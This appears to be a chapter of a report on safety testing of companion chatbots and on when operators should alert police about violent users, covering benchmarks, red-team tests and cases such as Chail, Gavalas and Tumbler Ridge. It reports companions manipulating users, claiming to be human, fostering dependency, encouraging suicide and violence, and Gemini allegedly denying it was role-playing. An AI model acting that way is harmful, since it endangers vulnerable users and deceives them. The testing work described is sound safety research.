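*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models this way. The researchers started with 13 categories of harm that earlier researchers had drawn from Replika conversations. Nine of these, such as hate speech, self-harm and invasion of privacy, are risks for any chatbot. The other four concern the relationship itself: disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation, and infidelity, which includes a companion declaring its love for somebody else. The researchers used a model to split the categories into 135 specific behaviours, such as denying something the user remembers correctly to make him doubt his memory. They then checked each behaviour by hand.

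The researchers created the users by combining attributes such as age, mood, money troubles and number of close friends. GPT-4o removed impossible combinations, such as a married schoolchild, and the researchers drew 100 users for each category, or 1,300 in all. For each user, GPT-4o then wrote a suitable companion and a two-sentence scenario. The scenario gave the user a reason to confide in the companion and a next move that might draw out the harmful behaviour.

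An operator could build its own list in the same way, adding whatever its users complain about. The list should also include ordinary users who want nothing dangerous, because all 1,300 of these settings test for a failure, and a companion that refused every message would get a perfect score.

### Holding conversations of several lengths

The simulated user is instructed to push the companion toward a specific harm. The model playing the companion receives only its character and the conversation so far. It isn't told about the test, because knowing could make it behave better. Liao and colleagues ran every setting with conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges. This produced 52,000 conversations across the ten models, of which 819 ended early because the simulated user's safety filter stopped them. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, assessed the rest. The table gives the unsafe rate,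 which is the share of conversations in which the companion showed the harmful behaviour.

| Model playing the companion | One exchange | Seven exchanges | Average of the four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% | 6.70% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% | 6.99% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 9.62% | 7.97% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 11.54% |
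| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 32.21% | 22.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% | 27.33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% | 36.48% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% | 40.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 43.18% |
| All ten | 9.80% | 28.14% | 20.68% |

An operator's choice of model therefore matters a great deal. Open-weight models appear near both the top and the bottom of the table, so an operator can't judge a model's safety by whether its weights are public.

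A one-exchange test would miss most of these failures. At the average rate, about 2,814 of 10,000 seven-exchange conversations would be unsafe. The companion's first reply would be unsafe in only 462 of these unsafe conversations (16.42%). Of the other 2,352, about 1,226 would stay safe through the third reply, and about 448 would not become unsafe until the sixth or seventh.

In the separate one-exchange conversations, 9.80% of replies were unsafe, about twice the 4.62% rate for first replies in the longer conversations. The simulated user may have pressed harder with only one message, or the judge may have overlooked mild early failures in a long transcript. Depending on which figure is the better guide, a one-exchange test misses between two-thirds and five-sixths of the failures that seven exchanges reveal. Seven exchanges is still very few for a companion, and the unsafe rate was still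 rising at that point for eight of the ten models, though more slowly than before.

The averages also combine harms that differ greatly in severity. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest unsafe rate overall but failed 27% of the infidelity tests. Because every category has the same number of settings, those failures account for more than half of its average. A companion that says it has fallen for someone else may hurt its user, but few people would consider that as serious as explaining a method of suicide. An operator should set a separate limit for each harm, because a single average could improve while the most dangerous category got worse.

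Still, the five safest models failed more of the tests in the four relationship categories (9.54%) than in the other nine (6.37%). This is probably because developers have spent much less time training models on jealousy than on avoiding hate speech and drug advice, which they have worked on for years.

### Checking the judge against people

Nobody could read 51,181 transcripts closely, so the result is only as good as the judge model. Liao and colleagues chose theirs by having people label 390 conversations and comparing three candidates with them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

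κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when failures are rare. If five conversations in 100 are unsafe, a judge that labels all 100 safe agrees with human raters 95% of the time but detects none of the unsafe ones. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so the judge's κ is zero.

Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with human ratings was κ = 0.95, compared with 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Sonnet rated 18.65% of the conversations unsafe, close to the 17.27% that people did. When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the companion, only about six of 130 conversations were unsafe, and κ fell to 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.11 for GPT-4o. One or two disagreements change κ considerably when there are so few failures, but a tester should still check a judge on the safest companion as well as the least safe.

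The judge in this test also had an easy job because it knew which behaviour to look for. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) asked 20 models to judge real conversations without that help in *AICompanionBench*. They collected 43,851 snippets that Replika users had posted as screenshots on Reddit, selected 2,123 of them, and had each model label every selected snippet as one of eight kinds of harm or as "no harm". Accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. Larger models usually did better, but extra reasoning before answering didn't reliably help.

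Manipulation was the hardest category. Even the best model was right only 75% of the time when it applied that label. The models also raised many false alarms. Mistral Medium 3 labelled 417 of the 465 harmless conversations (90%) as harmful. Some models mistook a shared horror story for physical aggression. A small Qwen3 model had the lowest false-alarm rate, 3%, but classified only about half of all conversations correctly.

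These rates probably overstate how much trouble judges would have with everyday chat. Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so every harmless conversation in the collection is one that several models had wrongly flagged. One person decided the final labels after seeing the models' predictions. Almost half of the collection falls under sexual behaviour, which the researchers define to include sexual conversations that the user enjoyed. An operator that allows adult romance would need a different definition before using this collection to choose a judge.

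A judge's mistakes distort results most when the companion is good. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If an automated judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe conversations, a companion that fails in 20% of conversations will appear to fail in 22%. One that fails in 1% will appear to fail in 5.9%, and about 85% of its recorded failures will be false. People therefore need to read the flagged conversations once a companion is fairly safe.

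### Training a classifier on the failures

Liao and colleagues used the failed conversations to train a safety classifier called CompanionGuard. They made two examples from each conversation. One ended just before the first unsafe reply and was labelled safe, and the other ended with that reply and was labelled unsafe. This trains the classifier to respond to the unsafe reply instead of the emotional conversation leading up to it. A version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 45.9% of safe examples, compared with 27.05% for CompanionGuard.

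Judging by its scores, CompanionGuard caught about 74% of the unsafe replies among 857 examples kept out of training. It was much better than existing classifiers at naming the kind of harm, averaging 68 out of 100 across the categories, while the best existing safety classifier scored 37 under the same rules. It was poor at noticing disregard for the user's feelings, scoring 24.

CompanionGuard wrongly flagged 27% of safe replies, which would make it unusable for blocking messages in a live app. However, its safe examples were unusually hard to judge, as they came from conversations about to go wrong. It could more reasonably be used to select conversations for a slower check. The labels are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them knowing which harm each conversation tested for, and when it judged the shortened conversations without that knowledge, it matched those labels only 72%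 of the time.

### Testing the product people actually use

A companion app adds hidden instructions, memory and filters to its language model, so testing the model alone can make the app look better or worse than it is. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the Replika app itself, using software that typed messages into it through a web browser.

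They created nine simulated users, eight of them men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. A clinical psychologist chose the most convincing descriptions. The simulated users then filled in standard questionnaires and scored in the severe or clinical range for their conditions. The questionnaires are a weak check, since a model told that it is depressed can easily answer them as a depressed person would but still fail to talk like one for an hour.

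Each user first exchanged about 40 getting-to-know-you messages with a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend, because companions may behave differently once they have some history with a user. The user and companion then went through scenarios of about 15 exchanges each. A second model scored each message on how well it suited the user and the scenario, and sent weak ones back to be rewritten up to twice.

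GPT-5, acting as judge, rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. Those replies seem to include the introductory chat, and in the risky scenarios alone the rate was about 18%. Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies and set a boundary or refused in 1.4%. When a user stated an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful.

The rate of harmful replies varied widely by subject. It was zero when users were actively considering suicide and in the scenarios about anxiety. But it reached 62.5% when users with an eating disorder wanted to make up for having eaten, and 56.2% when traumatised users described drinking or drug use. Replika also told a withdrawn, depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Its safeguards may have detected open talk of suicide but not a harmful plan that sounded like self-discipline or devotion.

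In the scenario about violent fantasies, 31.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, or about five of roughly 16. Because the sample was this small and all the replies were to one simulated man, the result shows that Replika could validate such fantasies, but not how often it would do so with other users.

Using GPT-5 as the judge adds more uncertainty. It agreed with people on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if people found harm about as often as GPT-5 did, the κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.49. The total could still be nearly right if missed harms and false alarms cancelled out, but many individual labels would be wrong.

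Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and found 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful, again mostly where the chatbot supported a user in a dangerous state of mind. On that platform, the choice of character can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes a test of five characters presented as therapists, but a character playing a cartoon villain might fail in quite different ways.

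### Posing as 13-year-olds planning attacks

In 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN published *Killer Apps*, the best-known test of whether chatbots would help a violent user. It covered ten products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The testers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used 18 scenarios set in the United States and Europe, including school attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues.

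Every scenario had four messages. Two suggested that the user might be considering violence, and two asked for practical help, such as finding a target or a weapon, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The testers ran each scenario twice and scored the answers to the requests for help, which made 72 answers per product and 720 in all.

Eight of the ten products, including Replika and Character.AI, helped in more than half of their answers. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports CCDH's finding that the worst two were Perplexity, which helped in 100% of its answers, and Meta AI, which helped in 97%. Claude refused in 49 of 72 answers, or 68%. My AI refused in 54%, according to the key findings reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent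 crimes*. Only Claude regularly tried to talk the user out of an attack, doing so in 76% of its answers.

With 72 answers, the margin of error around My AI's 54% is about 12 percentage points, so it may not really refuse more often than it helps. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI could also be chance, but the gap between those two and Claude is far too large for that.

Character.AI was the only product that openly encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases. It suggested that one user assault a politician he disliked and that another shoot the head of a health insurer. Gizmodo reports that a notice about filtered content appeared only after the second suggestion, too late to keep the user from reading it. The testers had chosen the character Gojo Satoru, a fighter from a Japanese cartoon, whose violent story may have contributed to the replies. That doesn't excuse them, since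 a chatbot playing a fighter can still refuse to encourage a boy to attack a real person, but it makes the seven cases poor evidence about the platform's other characters.

Most of the companies replied that the results were out of date or that they had already fixed the problems. In the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a Meta spokesperson said the company "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Microsoft said it had made fixes too, Google and OpenAI said they had since moved to newer models, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. Outsiders can check claims about fixes and new models by running the same scenarios again. The disclaimers are a weaker answer, because telling a boy who already wants to hurt someone that a character is fictional doesn't make its encouragement harmless.

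A more serious objection is that much of the help was trivial, since anyone can find a school's address or a gun shop with a search engine. But some answers compared the injuries that different materials would cause, and the user had already shown signs of wanting to hurt people. A chatbot can connect a request to such earlier messages. In one refusal, Claude cited the user's questions about revenge and school stabbings as its reason for not helping him find knives.

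The test would have measured this skill better with a comparison group of accounts that asked only for the practical help, without the two worrying messages. The difference in refusals would have shown how much each chatbot reacted to the signs of danger. Without that comparison, a chatbot that refuses every question about knives looks as good as one that recognises a threat. Four messages from a new account also can't show how a companion treats someone who has confided in it for months.

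### Tests by campaigners and reporters

Other groups have tested companion apps by talking to them. In 2025 Common Sense Media, working with psychiatrists at Stanford, examined Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, an app that advertises companions with lasting memory. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Earlier that year *MIT Technology Review* reported on Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who deliberately pushes chatbots to extremes. His Nomi companion encouraged him to kill himself and described ways to do it. He was in no danger. When he reported the exchange to Nomi's developer, the company replied that it did not want to censor its companion.

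ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American parents' group, tested Character.AI with accounts registered to children and logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and what it called addiction. Characters claimed to be human, complained of feeling abandoned and demanded more of the child's time. Some told the child to hide a romance from their parents.

Such tests are good at finding failures that nobody thought to list, and a single transcript can prove that a serious one is possible. But they measure frequency poorly, because a count of 173 could come from 200 replies or 20,000, and testers looking for trouble will steer towards it. A developer can base new scenarios on these transcripts and then measure how often the failure occurs.

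Testing a live product can also reveal whether the people around a user get the help the company promises. In October 2026, researchers linked parents' accounts to four ChatGPT accounts registered to simulated 13-year-olds in different countries. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the researchers judged 49 of 120 first answers harmful. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received nothing five days after the test ended. One pair of accounts per country is too few to show whether the country made the difference, but an alert that failed in two of four cases needs investigating. That month, Common Sense Media also rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls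 ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Why an unsafe rate is not a rate of harm

Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate of 43.18% comes from tests in which Liao and colleagues told simulated users to press for a particular harm. They chose the model that pressed most effectively to play those users, so the rate isn't an estimate of the share of real users the companion would harm. In a smaller comparison with the same companions and scenarios, the overall unsafe rate was 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did.

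Even the ranking of companion models can depend on which model simulates the user. When Gemini 3.8 Flash simulated the user, GPT-5.6 Luna looked like the safer companion, scoring 3.10% against Gemini's 6.98% (lower is safer). When Luna simulated the user, Gemini looked slightly safer, at 6.20% against Luna's 6.92%. Each figure comes from about 130 conversations, so these differences reflect only a few conversations. Testers should use several simulated users and distrust any ranking that changes with them.

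To estimate harm in ordinary use, an operator also needs to know how often each dangerous situation arises. OpenAI found that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. If the same share of a companion's users did, and it responded badly to a hypothetical 5% of them, it would fail 75 people a week for every million weekly users. Tests with simulated users would give only a rough estimate of the real failure rate.

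Real conversations give a better idea of ordinary use. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were purely role-play. They looked for 14 user behaviours that may indicate too much emotional reliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether a reaction was justified. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found harm linked to the relationship, such as distress or dependency, in 10.5% of the histories.

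The 63.2% doesn't measure how many users are dependent, because the most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a real companion, could mean no more than asking a character about its life as a spy. Five histories contained about 60% of the messages with any of these signs. Nguyen and colleagues want operators to respond to signs that recur and combine, since any one of them is often harmless.

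Software may be able to find such patterns. Open-weight models met the researchers' standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours, but failed on the two rarest, which appeared only six times in total. The test sets contained one positive example for every four negative ones. Most of these behaviours are far rarer in everyday conversations, so a larger share of the alerts would be false. People had also removed the role-play by hand, a step an operator would have to automate.

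### Testing again after every change

A test shows only how a product behaved on the day of the test. After OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, CCDH repeated an earlier test in which it had posed as 13-year-olds asking about subjects such as self-harm. The share of harmful answers had risen from 43% to 53%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). OpenAI's clinicians found that a later update of GPT-5 handled difficult conversations about suicide better than GPT-4o, but their questions were different from CCDH's. So when a company says it has moved to a newer model, a particular failure may remain. Sometimes nobody can check, as with Character.AI, which figures in most of the tests described here and is now bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show.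 Now It's Bankrupt* (2026).

An operator can run its whole set of scenarios before each change to the model, persona, memory or filters, and again on the live app afterwards. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real rise in the unsafe rate from chance. With 1,300 conversations for each version, a rise from 4% to 6% is just large enough to detect, but with 72 conversations, even a rise from 4% to 10% could easily be chance.

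The operator has to keep some test scenarios secret from the people who train the companion. After they train it on a conversation it failed, a good score on that scenario may mean only that it has learned the right answer for that case. The operator can replace used scenarios with new ones based on users' complaints and on failures that reviewers find in real conversations.

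## Deciding when to alert the police about a user

A user who tells a companion chatbot that he wants to kill someone may be letting off steam, writing a story or giving the only warning of an attack. Violent thoughts are common. In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported that most of the American students they surveyed, both men and women, had imagined killing somebody. Few people mention such thoughts to friends, but many will tell a chatbot that never seems shocked. The operator may then hold evidence of a planned attack that no relative, teacher or doctor has, mixed in with harmless angry messages from other users.

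### Jaswant Singh Chail and the Queen

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer came across Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences. The judge described Chail's conversations with a Replika companion in his sentencing remarks, *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023).

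Chail joined Replika on 2 December and named his companion chatbot Sarai. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether she still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

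He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. He had told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. His sister and about thirty other people received a video of his threat at 8:06 on Christmas morning, a few minutes before he met the officer and eight days after the name of his target first appeared in the chat logs.

The case is weak evidence that a chatbot can turn a harmless person into an attacker. Early in 2021, Chail had already thought of killing the Queen, and he bought the crossbow in November, before he opened the app. The judge found that he had become psychotic by Christmas but had the idea before he became ill. The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. Two psychiatrists thought so, though they disagreed about whether he was psychotic. One said that his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to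 its encouragement, and the other said that its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Earlier in the month it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and decided to give himself up, and Hilliard accepted that account. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and a further five years on licence.

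The judge said nothing to suggest that anyone at Luka, Replika's operator, read the messages before the arrest. A reviewer who had seen them on Christmas Eve would have known the target and the date, which is enough to alert the police under any sensible rule.

### From an automatic flag to a police referral

Usually, software flags a conversation, and a person then reviews it and decides whether to do nothing, warn the user, ban the account or report the user to the police. OpenAI described a process like this in August 2025. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's reviewers could contact the police if they decided a user posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI said at the time that it did not report users who threatened only themselves.

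The software's main difficulty is that violent words have many innocent uses. OpenAI points out that people discuss violence with ChatGPT in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A companion's memory of earlier conversations can clarify what the user means, if the memory is accurate.

A reviewer needs to read enough of the conversation to tell whether the user has gone from expressing feelings to preparing to act, for example by buying a weapon, visiting a place or choosing a date. The reviewer also has to recognise role-play and may have to interpret unfamiliar slang from another country. A stranger therefore reads some of the user's most private messages, usually without the user's knowledge.

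A ban stops the chatbot from giving the user any more help, but the operator can no longer see what the user does next. A user who has just lost his only confidant may also become more dangerous. In doubtful cases, an operator could instead keep the account open with tighter limits and have a person check it every few days. That costs more and means watching someone who may have done nothing wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI announced intermediate measures of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain warning signs, and that it will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence.

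To alert the police, the company has to work out who the user is and which police force to contact. A payment card or telephone number may identify the user, but an IP address often gives only a rough location. If an app uses another company's language model, the model's developer may detect the threat while only the app's operator knows the user's name, so their contract should specify which of them contacts the police.

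A banned user can open another account with a new email address. The company can check new accounts for the same phone number, payment card or device, though each check makes anonymous use harder for everyone. It generally can't stop him from taking his plans to another company's chatbot, where nobody knows about the ban.

### Jonathan Gavalas and the 38 flags

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. Most of what follows is the family's allegation, reported in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* (2026). Jonathan Gavalas was going through a divorce and began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as shopping advice. Within weeks it was speaking to him as if it were his wife and calling him its king. It told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service, and it advised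 him to buy weapons "off the books".

In late September, the family says, Gemini sent him to a storage centre near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would become Gemini's body. It urged him to cause a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the evidence and any witnesses. He went, armed with knives, but no truck came. On 1 October it sent him back to retrieve a mannequin from a storage room, but he couldn't get in. He died by suicide the next day, after Gemini had allegedly encouraged him to join it by leaving his body.

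The lawsuit also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes these as flags for queries related to self-harm and violence. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says it isn't clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

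That gap matters because what went wrong depends on whether anyone read the conversations. If nobody did, Google lacked a working way to get flagged conversations from its software to its staff. A simple rule could have fixed this, such as having a person read any account's conversations after its fifth flag in a week. If somebody did read them and took no action, the reviewer's judgement or instructions were at fault. A high number of flags alone wouldn't justify calling the police, since someone writing a crime novel could also set off a flag every day.

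Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. It also said that its models "are not perfect". Wallman reports in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* that a Google spokesperson called the exchanges fantasy role-playing. But the family says Gavalas asked Gemini directly whether this was role-play and that it answered no.

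Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's argument that the claims really concern what the chatbot said, and that applying product liability law to ideas raises difficult questions under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The latest reported step is Google's July 2026 reply in support of its motion. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that the company argued that decisions about when Gemini should refuse to answer are editorial judgements, which cannot be the basis of such a claim.

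If the allegations are true, the most urgent step was to stop Gemini's replies. Calling the police while it kept generating fictional missions would have sent officers to a frightened man who had been told to expect hostile agents.

### Tumbler Ridge and the change of threshold

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

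OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025, and about a dozen employees reviewed what she had written about gun violence, as Van Dort recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police. When the police released her name after the attack, the company found that she had used a second account.

Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Reviewers in June 2025 had looked for "credible and imminent planning" and found none. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. Under the new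 rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June to the police.

The old threshold seems to have failed even though reviewers may have applied it correctly, because an attack that comes eight months later isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. A test for imminence works for a man loading a gun, but school attackers often plan for months, and the best time to intervene may be long before they choose a date. O'Leary still described the aim as finding a risk of imminent violence, so if reviewers would now report the same account, they must be reading "imminent" more loosely.

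She also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. A looser threshold for new cases did nothing about a person OpenAI had already banned. When a company changes its rules, it should review recent bans under the new rules, starting with bans for violence.

In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local services, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review how sensitive its automatic flags are.

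The victims, their families and the province have sued OpenAI. British Columbia and the local school board filed their case in September, alleging that the company chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that plaintiffs also allege OpenAI twice rejected employees' recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports the allegation that the shooter used ChatGPT to prepare for the attack. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

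On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs had quoted her chats selectively. The public may soon be able to check these claims, because a judge had just refused to keep the conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions.

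Those figures are evidence against the charge that ChatGPT willingly assisted her, though 1,800 refusals don't rule out a few dangerous answers. They are a weaker defense for OpenAI against the charge that it should have warned someone, because each refusal was also a sign of an improper request, and a person should review any user who receives hundreds of them. Some of the refusals seem to date from after the ban, since OpenAI says she complained about updates made in the autumn of 2025.

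### Why most flags point to harmless people

It is easy to pick out the warning signs in one conversation after an attack. An operator has to find them beforehand among hundreds of millions of users. If a share p of users are planning an attack, and a detector flags a share s of those users and a share f of everyone else, the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

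Suppose that 900 million people use a chatbot, about as many as use ChatGPT each week, and that over a year one in a million of them plans a serious attack and reveals it. The software flags 99% of these 900 people and 0.1% of the others. Of the flagged users, a careful reviewer refers 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A more cautious reviewer refers 99% and 5%. All these rates are invented, and the software's are probably better than any real system could achieve.

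| Stage | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | about 900 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 891 | about 900,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Referred by the careful reviewer | 802 | about 9,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Referred by the more cautious reviewer | 882 | about 45,000 | 1 in 52 |

Even this excellent software is wrong about 99.9% of the people it flags, so sending its flags straight to the police would be indefensible. Human review would remove nearly all of the false flags, and a large company could afford it. At ten minutes per flag, the work would occupy about 90 full-time employees. But 11 of every 12 people the careful reviewer refers to the police would still be harmless.

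The last two rows show that with a lower threshold, 80 more attackers are found, but 36,000 more harmless people are reported to the police, or 450 for each additional attacker.

The result depends heavily on how rare attackers are, which nobody knows. If one user in 100,000 were planning serious violence, as might be true if the count included planned attacks on wives and former partners, almost half of the careful reviewer's referrals would be correct. A company can learn its own rate only by finding out what happened to the people it reported.

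OpenAI has published very little of this information. It made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but gave no earlier figure for comparison. It plans to begin regular safety reports in early 2027. The careful reviewer in the example would make about 2,450 referrals a quarter, so OpenAI's real threshold may be much stricter. To judge whether it is too strict, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers examined and banned, how many referrals led the police to a real danger, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without anybody reporting them.

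### The therapist's duty to warn

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge raise the question of whether a chatbot company has the same duty to strangers that a therapist has. That duty comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. California has since limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

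The reasons for the duty partly apply to companions. Like a therapist, a companion encourages people to say what they would hide from others, and its operator may be the only one able to prevent a death. The court thought confidentiality should give way when someone's life was at stake, and there seems to be no good reason for a company's promise of privacy to count for more than a doctor's.

But a therapist has met the patient, has been trained to assess danger and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. She can ask another question, change the treatment or have the patient admitted to hospital, whereas a reviewer has only a transcript and a few minutes to judge it. The base rates differ too, since a therapist who acts on one threat in her career will not report 9,000 harmless people to the police. Many companion users also never agreed to anything like treatment, and may have chosen a chatbot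 to avoid a professional.

OpenAI relies on this difference. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told the court it lacks a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The therapist's rule might not cover an attack on a school even if the court imposed it, because the attacker may not have named a victim. Chail's threat would have fitted the rule much better. OpenAI's voluntary criteria are now broader in this respect, as they allow a referral when the user has named no target.

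The analogy is least useful in a case like Gavalas's. A therapist who told a patient to stage an explosion would be responsible for far more than failing to warn someone. If a chatbot has supplied the delusion and the plan, asking whether its maker should have told somebody understates the company's role in creating the danger.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that there were no common law rulings on how chatbot developers should respond to troubling conversations, and that a court would eventually have to decide whether developers have a duty to protect people. The Tarasoff case suggests that alerting the police may not be enough, because the psychologist in that case did alert them.

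### Whether to report sooner

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attacker may kill eight people, while an unnecessary police visit usually means an unpleasant hour for someone. The police can also check what a company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has already threatened the same person. A conversation that leaves a reviewer unsure may alarm an officer who knows about an earlier complaint from a neighbour. And people planning violence have no reason to tell a chatbot their target, means and timing, so a rule that requires all three will miss many of them.

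But some visits go badly wrong. OpenAI has noted the danger of sending police to people who may have broken no law, and Van Dort notes that officers can startle someone and escalate the situation, especially if the person is psychotic or holding something that resembles a weapon. Suppose one wrongful visit in 1,000 caused serious injury, and the police stopped a quarter of the attackers they heard about. The more cautious reviewer in the table would then prevent 20 more attacks, but 36 more harmless people would be seriously injured. If only one wrongful visit in 100,000 caused serious injury, the lower threshold would be much easier to defend. How the police respond therefore matters as much as where the company sets its threshold, and a visit from a mental health team would often be better than one from armed officers.

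A referral also puts a user's intimate messages into police files, even if the police never visit him. The messages may stay there long after the suspicion has passed. In some countries the police would be more interested in a user's politics or homosexuality than in his violent fantasies. A global company can't apply one referral rule everywhere without considering what each country's police will do with the information.

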